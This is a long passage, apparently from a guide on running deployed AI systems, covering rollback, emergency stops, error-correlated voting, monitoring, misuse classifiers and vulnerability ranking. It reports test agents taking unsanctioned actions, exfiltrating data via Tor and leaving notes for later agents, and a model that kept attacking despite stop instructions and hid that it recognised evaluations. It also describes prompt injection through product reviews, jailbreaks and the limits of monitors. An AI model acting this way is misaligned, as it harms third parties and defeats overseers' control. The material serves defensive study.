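The rule works only if "fail" is defined in a way that software can check, such as a missing or garbled reply. Under that definition, a fluent answer that misstates the refund policy would count as a success.

Exclusion can also spread a failure. If three servers each run at 70% of capacity, removing one raises the load on the other two to 105%. They slow down and start failing to reply, so the rule removes them too. The retailer needs spare capacity or a limit on how many servers the rule can exclude.

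Failover means switching to a standby copy of the model. A host that is down 1% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If two such hosts fail independently, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. But if they share a data centre that loses power for ten hours, both are down for the full ten hours.

The Claude bugs show that a second host can help even when it runs the same model. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that also offers Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two bugs didn't affect outside platforms. A business that was ready to switch to Bedrock could have avoided most of the trouble. Switching hosts would not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery, because every copy of the update had the same weights.

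If no copy of the model is trustworthy, the application can fall back to something simpler. The retailer's assistant could show the written returns policy, or look up an order without using a model. These replacements do less, but engineers can predict what they'll do. They also shouldn't depend on the component that failed, since a backup model behind the same broken filter would fail too.

Falling back to people works only if enough staff are available. Suppose 120 customers an hour ask about refunds and each conversation takes six minutes. The retailer would need 12 people answering continuously. With four on shift, the queue would grow by 80 customers an hour. The retailer could take phone numbers and promise to call back, but it should decide that beforehand and tell customers how long they'll wait.

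### Rolling back, stopping and restarting

Rollback requires a pinned version, which is an exact, saved version that changes only when someone deliberately replaces it. The retailer can keep the old weights file of an open-weight model itself, but it depends on the provider to keep old versions of a hosted model available.

As well as pinning the weights, a company needs to save the system prompt, serving software, filters and settings that worked together, because all three Claude bugs lay outside the weights. Rollback is useful partly because it doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis. Anthropic rolled back the second bug on 2 September, eight days after it appeared. It rolled back the third between 4 and 12 September, on different dates for different models. On Sonnet 4, engineers couldn't reproduce the third bug but reverted the change as a precaution.

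Even a planned rollback takes time. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT-4o wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst effects, then began the full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Changing the prompt was a sensible stopgap, and a retailer using a hosted model can often do the same.

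An emergency stop is for cases where continuing is more dangerous than losing the service. It should remove the system's power to act before anything else. For example, a retailer would first cancel its assistant's permission to issue refunds, then block new conversations, save the logs and shut the system down. Somebody on every shift needs the authority to do this without calling a meeting.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the alert did not come until 28 July. AISI then ended all its runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, which flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and is now introducing it.

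Instructing a model to stop is not a reliable way to stop it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack on the software project with simulated tools. Mythos 5 was working from a written summary of its progress. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, which might work better, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for an emergency stop.

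Mythos 5 did better when the researchers asked it directly about the consequences. After about four additions, it answered more than half the time that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Five of the other six models compared also attacked frequently in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. A possible safeguard, then, is for the operator to describe each risky action to a separate copy of the model, ask whether it would harm anyone, and block the action if the answer is yes.

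That safeguard might still have failed in July. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, for instance that the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers keep. A dependable way to stop a model acts on things outside it, such as its network connection and passwords. AISI (2026) similarly concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

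A controlled restart after a stop should begin with a clean-up. In the July test, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Restarting an agent without deleting such leftovers could cause the same failure again. Before restarting its assistant, the retailer would have to remove the planted review, change any passwords the assistant had used, and check for refunds still waiting in the payment system.

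The retailer would then return traffic in stages, perhaps to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. Small stages limit the damage but can easily miss rare faults. At 5,000 answers a day, a 1% trial produces 50 answers a day. A fault that affects one answer in a thousand has a 5% chance of appearing on the first day, and the retailer would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The trial also has to measure the right thing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both tried their changes on small groups first.

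### Failing closed and failing open

Safeguards, like models, can fail. If a filter crashes, the system can either fail closed (refuse service until the filter works again) or fail open (continue without it).

An agent with internet access should fail closed, meaning that it stops when its monitoring fails. If the program monitoring AISI's agents crashed during a test, pausing every run would waste some computing time, but continuing could expose people who never agreed to take part to an unmonitored attack.

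Failing open is right when refusing service is more dangerous than running without the control. For example, an ambulance service might use a model to translate emergency calls and a filter to remove names from the stored transcripts. If the filter crashes while someone is describing a heart attack, the translation should continue. The service can stop storing transcripts until the filter works again, which still protects most of the callers' privacy.

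For the retailer, the better choice depends on why the filter fails. Say the filter normally catches two wrong refunds an hour, worth $150 each. If it breaks at random, running without it would cost $300 an hour, while passing 120 refund questions to staff at $5 each would cost $600, so the retailer should fail open. But if a fraudster discovers that an extremely long message makes the filter time out, 20 false refunds in an hour would cost $3,000. A safeguard against attackers should therefore usually fail closed, because otherwise they can get past it by breaking it.

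The choice can differ between parts of the assistant. The retailer could keep answering delivery questions without the filter and send only refunds to staff. The choice has to be deliberate, because code that treats a missing reply from the filter as "no problem found" makes the system fail open, perhaps without the programmer realising it.

### The arithmetic of voting

Quorum voting, in which the application acts only if enough models agree, can reduce even the errors a model makes in normal operation. How much it helps depends on whether the models err independently.

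If three models vote to approve or refuse each refund, and each model independently gets 5% of decisions wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, roughly a seventh of the rate for one model. The chance that two particular models are wrong and the third is right is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.2375%. The three possible pairs give a total of 0.7125%, and the chance that all three models are wrong adds 0.0125%.

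Now suppose that half of each model's errors have a shared cause, such as a badly worded returns policy that misleads all three. The shared cause makes all three models wrong at once in 2.5% of decisions. In the remaining 97.5%, each model is wrong about 2.56% of the time, which brings its overall error rate to 5%. These independent errors produce a wrong majority in another 0.19% of all decisions. The majority is therefore wrong in about 2.7% of decisions, nearly four times the rate for fully independent models.

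| In 10,000 refund decisions | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Two or more of three are wrong | 73 | 269 |
| All three are wrong | 1 | 250 |

The retailer wouldn't fix this by acting only when all three models agree and sending every other case to staff. If the errors were independent, about one wrong decision would get through per 10,000 cases. With the shared cause, 250 would get through, even if the retailer added more models, because the models agree on the wrong answer and staff never see those cases.

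Statisticians summarise the effect as a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the models always fail together. In the example, r is about 0.49, so the three models provide about as many effective votes as 1.5 independent ones.

### How often models make the same mistakes

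*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately developed versions of a program failed independently. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault.

Language models have even more in common, including much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the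 figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models from different companies also made similar errors. A business that picks the three best models on the market may therefore end up with three that tend to fail together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote among models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6 effective votes.

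Some of those errors may be defensible readings, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the panel chose the better of two answers, a separate task on which it was much more accurate.

Models' errors correlate even more strongly in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of human forecasters. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models predicted share prices, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation was 0.96, so the second and third models added almost nothing. These figures probably overstate the problem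 for refunds, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once, whereas the correct answer to a refund question is already in the retailer's records.

A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them and the best single model on 90.5%, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and their average accuracy was about 75%, so the paper's conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is a little too strong. Voting gives a company some protection against choosing a weak model when it can't tell which is best, but a company that has tested its models on its own questions should use the best one.

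Other work is more favourable to voting. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in committees of different models, the correlation between models' errors was low enough for voting to work in practice. It also describes committees as effective at protecting models that grade other models' work from prompt injection. Voting can stop a planted instruction that fools only one member, but an instruction that works on most members would win the vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that voting can succeed despite correlated errors when wrong answers are scattered. When five models calculate a refund, for example, the correct $340 wins if two models give it and the other three each give a different wrong amount. This doesn't help with yes-or-no decisions, because every wrong answer is the same.

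*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separately measures how often two models are both wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer. The second measure matters more for a quorum, because models that give different wrong answers fail to agree, and the question goes to a person. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, even when agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

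The retailer can estimate its risk from past decisions that staff have checked. Suppose two models are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, they'll both be wrong on two or three cases. If half their errors have a shared cause, they'll both be wrong on about 26. An afternoon's test is enough to show the difference. If the overlap is large, a third or fourth model probably isn't worth buying. A short program that compares the purchase date with the return window would be a better check on refunds, because it's unlikely to fail for the same reason as a language model.

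## Monitoring a model after deployment

Monitoring a model means measuring it while people use it, comparing the results with what its operator expects, and looking into any difference. Evaluation before release measures the model on questions its developers chose, and logging only records what happened. The furniture retailer could test its assistant thoroughly in March, save every conversation from April, and still not know in June that refunds had doubled if nobody counted them.

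### How monitoring differs from testing and logging

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) separates fixed tests for known risks from monitoring during training and deployment. Fixed tests make it easy to compare two versions of a model, because both answer the same questions. But they only catch problems that somebody thought to test for. For example, OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o. Customers also ask things no tester imagined, and a model can give different answers to the same question.

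Some models also recognise when they are being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes cases in a pre-release audit where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. If a model detects that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will treat customers.

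Monitoring finds a problem only after customers have encountered it, and for real questions there are usually no known correct answers to check the model's responses against.

A log becomes useful for monitoring once a person or a program calculates something from it and compares the result with an expected value. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, which covers any measurement after a system goes into at least partial operation, including data collection. Under that definition, the retailer's unread conversations would count as monitoring. An auditor should probably use the narrower definition, since unread logs don't protect anybody.

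### What NIST AI 800-4 found

NIST released the report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, in March 2026. It documents problems with monitoring but doesn't prescribe methods, metrics or thresholds. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes the main contribution as identifying and organising the challenges and reporting experts' views.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues credit about 200 outside experts and report more than 250 participants in total, although the three attendance figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

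This method is a good way to learn what practitioners worry about, but it can't show how common or serious each problem is. About 84 people at the largest workshop called themselves academic researchers, compared with about 42 who said they deployed or distributed AI systems (some chose both). The review also includes no papers published after June 2025, so it misses the monitors that AI companies introduced in 2026.

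The report sorts monitoring into six categories. The retailer examples in this table are illustrations, and the last column lists the problems Rao and colleagues found.

| Category | Example at the retailer | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | The share of delivery dates that are correct | Few agreed baselines or thresholds; poor tools for comparing models; too few reliable correct answers; drift is hard to detect; long-term tracking takes effort |
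| Operational: is the service consistent? | Response times and crashed servers | Logs are scattered across machines; indirect costs, such as staff time, are easy to miss |
| Human factors: how do people and the system interact? | Whether customers understand the answers | Little research on how people and systems influence each other; little knowledge of who the users are, what they want and how they behave; neglected usage data; feedback is hard to collect |
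| Security: is the system open to attack or misuse? | Instructions hidden in product reviews | A model may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance: does the system follow laws, standards and policies? | Whether the retailer deletes chats on time | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service; the rules are complicated and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts: what are the wider effects on people? | Whether wrongly refused refunds fall mostly on one group | No settled measures of benefit; incident records miss harm spread thinly over many people; open models are hard to follow after release |

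Workshop participants talked relatively more about human factors, while the papers paid more attention to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may therefore be underexplored. The retailer could easily overlook them, because an engineer can count crashed servers but has to talk to customers to find out whether they understood an answer about returns.

Other problems affected all six categories. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring tools, and some didn't know what to do after finding an anomaly. Metrics that suit one use often don't suit another, so it is difficult to build one tool for everyone. Companies have limited information about the models they buy and no settled way to report incidents to each other. Vendors release features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them, and human reviewers struggle to keep up as the number of users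 grows.

Participants described a lack of incentives to report incidents and said that companies may not build monitoring that customers won't pay for. Monitoring also needs computing power and qualified staff. Even a willing organisation can be slow. One participant complained that approval for a study involving human subjects can take months.

The report distinguishes gaps (neglected areas), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions, but acknowledges that they overlap. For example, it lists the detection of deceptive behaviour as a barrier, while the announcement lists it as a gap. The participants' open questions are surprisingly basic, such as who should monitor a system, who should fix the problems found, whether the effort should depend on the risk, and how to combine automated and human checks. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" That is a fair question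 about MDS-10, which requires continuous monitoring without saying how often to measure.

### From a baseline to an investigation

The retailer could build a simple monitor for refunds in five steps:

1. Choose a metric, meaning a number that software can calculate repeatedly. Here it's the share of answers that approve a refund.
2. Record a baseline, which is the metric's value while the assistant works properly. Over several ordinary weeks, it averages 4%.
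3. Set a threshold at which somebody should take a look, such as 6%.
4. Send an alert to a specific person when the metric crosses the threshold, with a link to the conversations behind it.
5. Investigate whether the change is real, and if so, what caused it.

The right threshold depends on the period over which the retailer measures the rate. With 5,000 answers a day, chance would rarely move the daily rate by more than about 0.8 percentage points from 4%, so a rate of 6% is a clear sign of a real change. But with 200 answers in an hour, chance would push the rate above 6% in about one hour out of 17. A retailer that checked every hour would get more than one false alarm a day, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them. The retailer could use a higher threshold for hourly checks and keep 6% for daily ones.

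Real traffic varies more than it does in this calculation. Refunds might rise every January as people return presents, so the retailer should compare January with the previous January if it can. It should also check the baseline period for problems, because if someone had planted the malicious review before the retailer started measuring, the monitor would treat the extra refunds as normal.

An investigation should start by checking the measurement, because a change in the logging software can look like a change in the model. If the rise is real, the engineer can break it down by server, software version and type of question. In the Claude case, comparing servers would have made the misrouting much easier to see.

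### Measuring drift

Drift is a change in a model's inputs or behaviour relative to a recorded baseline. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to check whether new applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a credit score. It compares the share of cases in each category now with the share at baseline:

PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a / b)

Here b is a category's share at baseline, a is its share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all categories. If nothing has changed, the index is zero. Suppose the retailer sorts its customers' messages by topic:

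| Topic | Baseline | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 60% | 50% | 0.0182 |
| Returns | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Refunds | 10% | 20% | 0.0693 |
| Other | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0875 |

For refunds, the calculation is (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 / 0.10), or about 0.069. Under a popular rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 is a moderate shift, and anything higher is a large one. The retailer's traffic therefore counts as stable, even though refund questions have doubled.

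The index does even worse on the refund attack. When the approval rate rises from 4% to 9%, and everything else falls from 96% to 91%, the PSI is 0.043. The index is useful for noticing broad changes that nobody predicted, but a retailer that already knows refunds are risky should put a threshold on refunds directly. The conventional cut-offs also don't adjust for sample size. In a sample of 100 messages, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.03 across these four topics.

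Input drift doesn't prove that the answers have got worse. The assistant may handle refund questions well, however many it receives. Many answers can also become wrong while customers' questions stay the same, for example if the retailer shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 and the assistant keeps quoting the old policy. Someone has to check the answers to find these errors.

### How many answers people need to check

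The most direct evidence of quality is a labelled sample, in which people mark randomly chosen answers as right or wrong. Small samples can't reveal small changes, though. Suppose 1% of answers are normally wrong and the retailer wants to notice a rise to 1.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. The approximate number of labelled answers it needs is:

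n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The old failure rate, p₀, is 0.01, and the new one, p₁, is 0.015. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The test is one-sided because the retailer is only looking for increases. The required sample is about 2,800 answers. In that sample, the retailer would expect 28 failures at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at about 37.

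If a reviewer takes a minute per answer, that's 47 hours of work. A retailer that labels 100 answers a day would need four weeks. In that time, an assistant giving 5,000 answers a day would produce about 700 extra wrong ones. Detecting a rise to 2% takes only about 800 labels. The calculation also assumes that the retailer knows the old rate precisely. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 6,100 answers from before the change and 6,100 from after.

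Repeating the test creates more false alarms. A retailer that ran a fresh 5% test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the assistant never changed. It could require stronger evidence each time, but then it would need more labels or miss more real increases.

Labels can also be wrong or late. A reviewer who reads a fluent answer without opening the order record may approve a false delivery date. Nobody can tell whether a promise of delivery on Friday was right until Friday. The retailer should give some answers to two reviewers to see how often they disagree. It must also choose a random sample of conversations for review, because if staff only review those that ended in a complaint, they'll get a much higher failure rate than the true one.

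### Automated graders and user reports

An automated grader is a model that marks another model's answers. It can check every answer the assistant gives, but its errors distort the measured failure rate. Suppose the grader catches 90% of wrong answers and mistakenly fails 2% of good ones. If the true failure rate is 1%, the measured rate is 2.88%, with 0.9 percentage points from wrong answers and 1.98 from good ones. If the true rate rises to 1.5%, the measured rate rises to 3.32%.

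The retailer can still detect the change, but it would need about 9,400 graded answers instead of 2,800 labelled ones. The assistant produces 9,400 answers in two days. If people have measured the grader's two error rates, the retailer can also calculate the true failure rate by subtracting 2 percentage points from the reported rate and dividing the result by 0.88, the difference between 90% and 2%.

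This correction stops working if the grader changes. If an update makes the grader wrongly fail 2.5% of good answers instead of 2%, the reported rate rises to about 3.4%, and the retailer would think its assistant had got worse. The retailer should therefore pin the grader's version and keep testing it against human labels. Those tests also help catch mistakes that the grader and the assistant share. Kim and colleagues showed that different models often choose the same wrong answer, so a grader may approve the errors that the assistant is most likely to make.

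User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, and users were the first to notice the three Claude bugs. But few people complain, and those who do aren't typical. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they're unhappy. If 50 customers a day get a wrong delivery date and 4% report it, the retailer gets two reports a day. Making the report button easier to find might double that number even if the assistant hasn't changed.

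Users also can't report mistakes they don't recognise, and have little reason to report mistakes in their favour, such as a refund they weren't owed. They might even give the assistant a good rating for flattering them, as happened with GPT-4o. Complaints are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for estimating how often the assistant fails.

### Why most alarms about rare harm are false

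AI companies also look for people who misuse their models, for instance to plan cyberattacks. Harmful requests are usually a tiny share of the total, so even an excellent detector flags more harmless requests than harmful ones.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
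|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests, or about 1%, are harmful. The detector is still useful, because a flagged request is about a hundred times as likely to be harmful as a random one. But a company that banned every flagged user would ban about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one.

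A second check can greatly reduce the number of flagged requests that people have to read. Suppose a slower, more careful model reviews the flagged requests and keeps 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. People would then need to read about 294 requests, of which 94 would be harmful. The careful model would read only 1% of the traffic, which saves most of the cost of running it on everything. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because a harmless request flagged by one detector is likely to be flagged by the next. Each extra stage also misses some harmful requests, and in this example six of the original 100 never reach a person.

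### Misuse classifiers

Anthropic has Claude check its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each response, prompting Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the system reuses the stored calculations from the conversation and only has to process the instruction and generate a short reply.

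On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate means about 10,000 mistaken flags per million harmless conversations, so the priority score is important for deciding which flagged conversations people read first. When a model assesses its own conversations, a trick that got it to help an attacker might also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. It is therefore sensible that Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several.

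Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how much misuse went undetected or how many bans were mistakes.

### Analysing usage without reading every conversation

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss a pattern across thousands. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find such patterns. A model summarises conversations, and the tool groups similar summaries so analysts can study the groups without reading the conversations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that Clio automatically anonymises and aggregates information and leaves out private details.

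In one case, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam meant to manipulate search results. No individual conversation broke the company's usage policy, so a check that reviewed each one separately could have passed them all. *Clio* (2024) also describes using the tool to look for unknown problems during periods of greater uncertainty.

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran this kind of analysis for outside researchers. It analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The pilot and the results in *Clio* both exclude business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. A hosted assistant like the retailer's would normally use the API, so these studies provide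 little evidence of how such assistants behave.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Other monitors examine the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers it calculates while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that tends to appear when the model is helping with an attack. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the service because the model calculates its activations anyway. A separate language model that checks every request can double that cost, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026.

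OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring models used inside the company. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and a response by people. As in the two-stage example, checks that use few resources cover everything, and more intensive ones are reserved for suspicious cases. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits samples of current traffic, which is important because testing only on known incidents can't show what the monitors usually miss.

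Probes detect only the patterns their developers trained them to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a more open-ended method, the natural language autoencoder. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the reward doesn't directly require them to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods.

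Companies want these tools partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less revealing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan a harmful action without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads only its text may not detect the plan until the model acts.

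For that reason, Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. On AI monitoring in general, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

*Rogue AI agents*, a forum post, argues that a readable internal signal improves safety only if it adds something to simpler checks on behaviour. This is the right standard. A company can apply it by running both kinds of monitor on the same traffic and counting the real problems that only the internal monitor finds. If there are none, the internal monitor has added little except more alerts.

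### Who can see what

Each company in the supply chain sees only part of what happens. If the retailer uses a hosted model, the evidence is usually divided like this:

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's internal activity and, where contracts allow, patterns across many customers | Whether a refund was really owed |
| Platform operator | Requests, responses, errors and delays on its own service | What the retailer did with an answer |
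| Retailer | Its own conversations, orders and complaints | The model's internal activity, and attacks on other businesses |
| Customer | Her own conversation, and whether the sofa arrived | Everyone else's conversations |

The provider might therefore notice the same hidden instruction at 50 shops, while the retailer might notice that its refunds have doubled. Neither has the whole explanation. They could exchange information, but Rao and colleagues, citing Pratt and Tanjaya, point to legal obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to share their information.

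Removing names from logs doesn't always protect privacy. If a log records that someone in a particular village asked on 3 May about returning a wheelchair-accessible desk, a neighbour might know who it was. The retailer could publish only weekly totals and leave out groups of fewer than 20 people. That would protect the customer but also hide an attack involving five accounts. *Clio* describes this as a trade-off between privacy and granularity, or level of detail.

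The retailer also has to decide how long to keep its records. It could delete the text after 30 days but keep each answer's topic, the software version and whether the assistant approved a refund. It could then still calculate drift and refund rates for years. But if staff discovered a slow attack two months after it began, they would no longer have the earliest messages. Keeping a small random sample of the text for longer, with restricted access, would preserve some evidence without storing everyone's conversations indefinitely.

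The retailer needs less private text if it measures outcomes instead. For example, the short program that checks purchase dates against the return window doesn't use the customer's messages. It also costs less than having a person or another model read the conversation, and it can run on every refund.

Switching to an open-weight model would also give the retailer access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, so the retailer wouldn't have to build everything itself. But it would have to pay for the extra computing and find someone who could tell a real warning from a plausible but false description. The refund check is a much better first step for a furniture shop.

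## Ranking vulnerabilities and setting deadlines to fix them

An operator that finds a weakness in its AI system has to decide how serious it is and how soon to fix it. TVM-08 leaves the number of days to the company, so the furniture retailer needs a ranking method and a timetable of its own. The usual methods come from ordinary software security, and they suit some AI weaknesses much better than others. Suppose the retailer's assistant has these three:

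- A bug in the serving software lets anyone who sends a specially built request run their own code on the server. Engineers call this remote code execution.
- The assistant can read web pages, including product reviews, and obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in them. This is indirect prompt injection.
- A cleverly worded prompt gets the model to answer a request that its provider trained it to refuse. This is a jailbreak.

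### Vulnerabilities and flaws

All three are vulnerabilities, because someone could exploit them. A flaw is any defect, whether or not an attacker could use it. If the assistant misstates one delivery date in a hundred, that's a flaw, but nobody gains from it. Usage varies, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also treats weaknesses that people can trigger by accident as vulnerabilities, which would include many ordinary flaws.

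Prompt injection and jailbreaks overlap, but they usually have different victims. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the provider has forbidden. In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent, and a third party has planted text that makes the assistant act against her interests or the retailer's.

Security teams track software vulnerabilities through the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives each one a number and lists the affected product and versions. The bug in the serving software fits this system well because the faulty lines of code are present in version 2.3 but absent from version 2.4, and a scanner can detect which version the retailer runs.

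Prompt-injection vulnerabilities can sometimes be catalogued like ordinary software flaws. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists one in GitLab, a platform for storing code, with the exact version numbers of the repaired releases. GitLab could release a fix because the weakness lay partly in how its own software built prompts. The retailer's vulnerability is harder to classify. The model tends to follow text that looks like an instruction, the application gives it reviews written by strangers, and the refund tool acts on the result, so any of the three companies involved could say the fault lies elsewhere. The attack may also work on only six attempts out of ten, which doesn't fit neatly into "affected" or "not affected".

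Jailbreaks fit the CVE system worst because they have no faulty line of code, and a new version of the model might resist one wording but fail against another. OpenAI (2025) leaves jailbreaks out of its policy on assigning CVE numbers and asks people to report them through separate safety channels. It also generally doesn't assign numbers to problems on its own servers. That makes sense for a catalogue that customers use to decide what to install, but even remote code execution can go unnumbered if it affects only a hosted service.

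The CVE Program is still deciding which AI weaknesses should get numbers in its catalogue. According to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a working group has drafted a playbook on the question and stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves. Similarly, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub security advisories for software that uses language models and found mostly familiar coding errors, such as code injection and command injection. When it sorted the advisories by AI-related risk, 44% involved the supply chain, 20% involved giving the model too much power to act, and 18% involved prompt injection. More than a third fell into several categories.

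This is good evidence that AI software inherits old bugs. It is only weak evidence that models are seldom at fault, because people file GitHub advisories about code, so jailbreaks would rarely appear there even if they were common.

### Where to report an AI flaw

Someone who discovers a jailbreak may struggle to find a company that accepts reports of it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) collected 140 mentions of AI-specific vulnerabilities from vendors' disclosure and bug bounty policies (a bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses). Prompt injection came up 14 times and jailbreaks 11. When vendors mentioned data poisoning or attempts to copy a model, they accepted reports of them over 80% of the time, but they were much less consistent about accepting reports of misuse of AI features.

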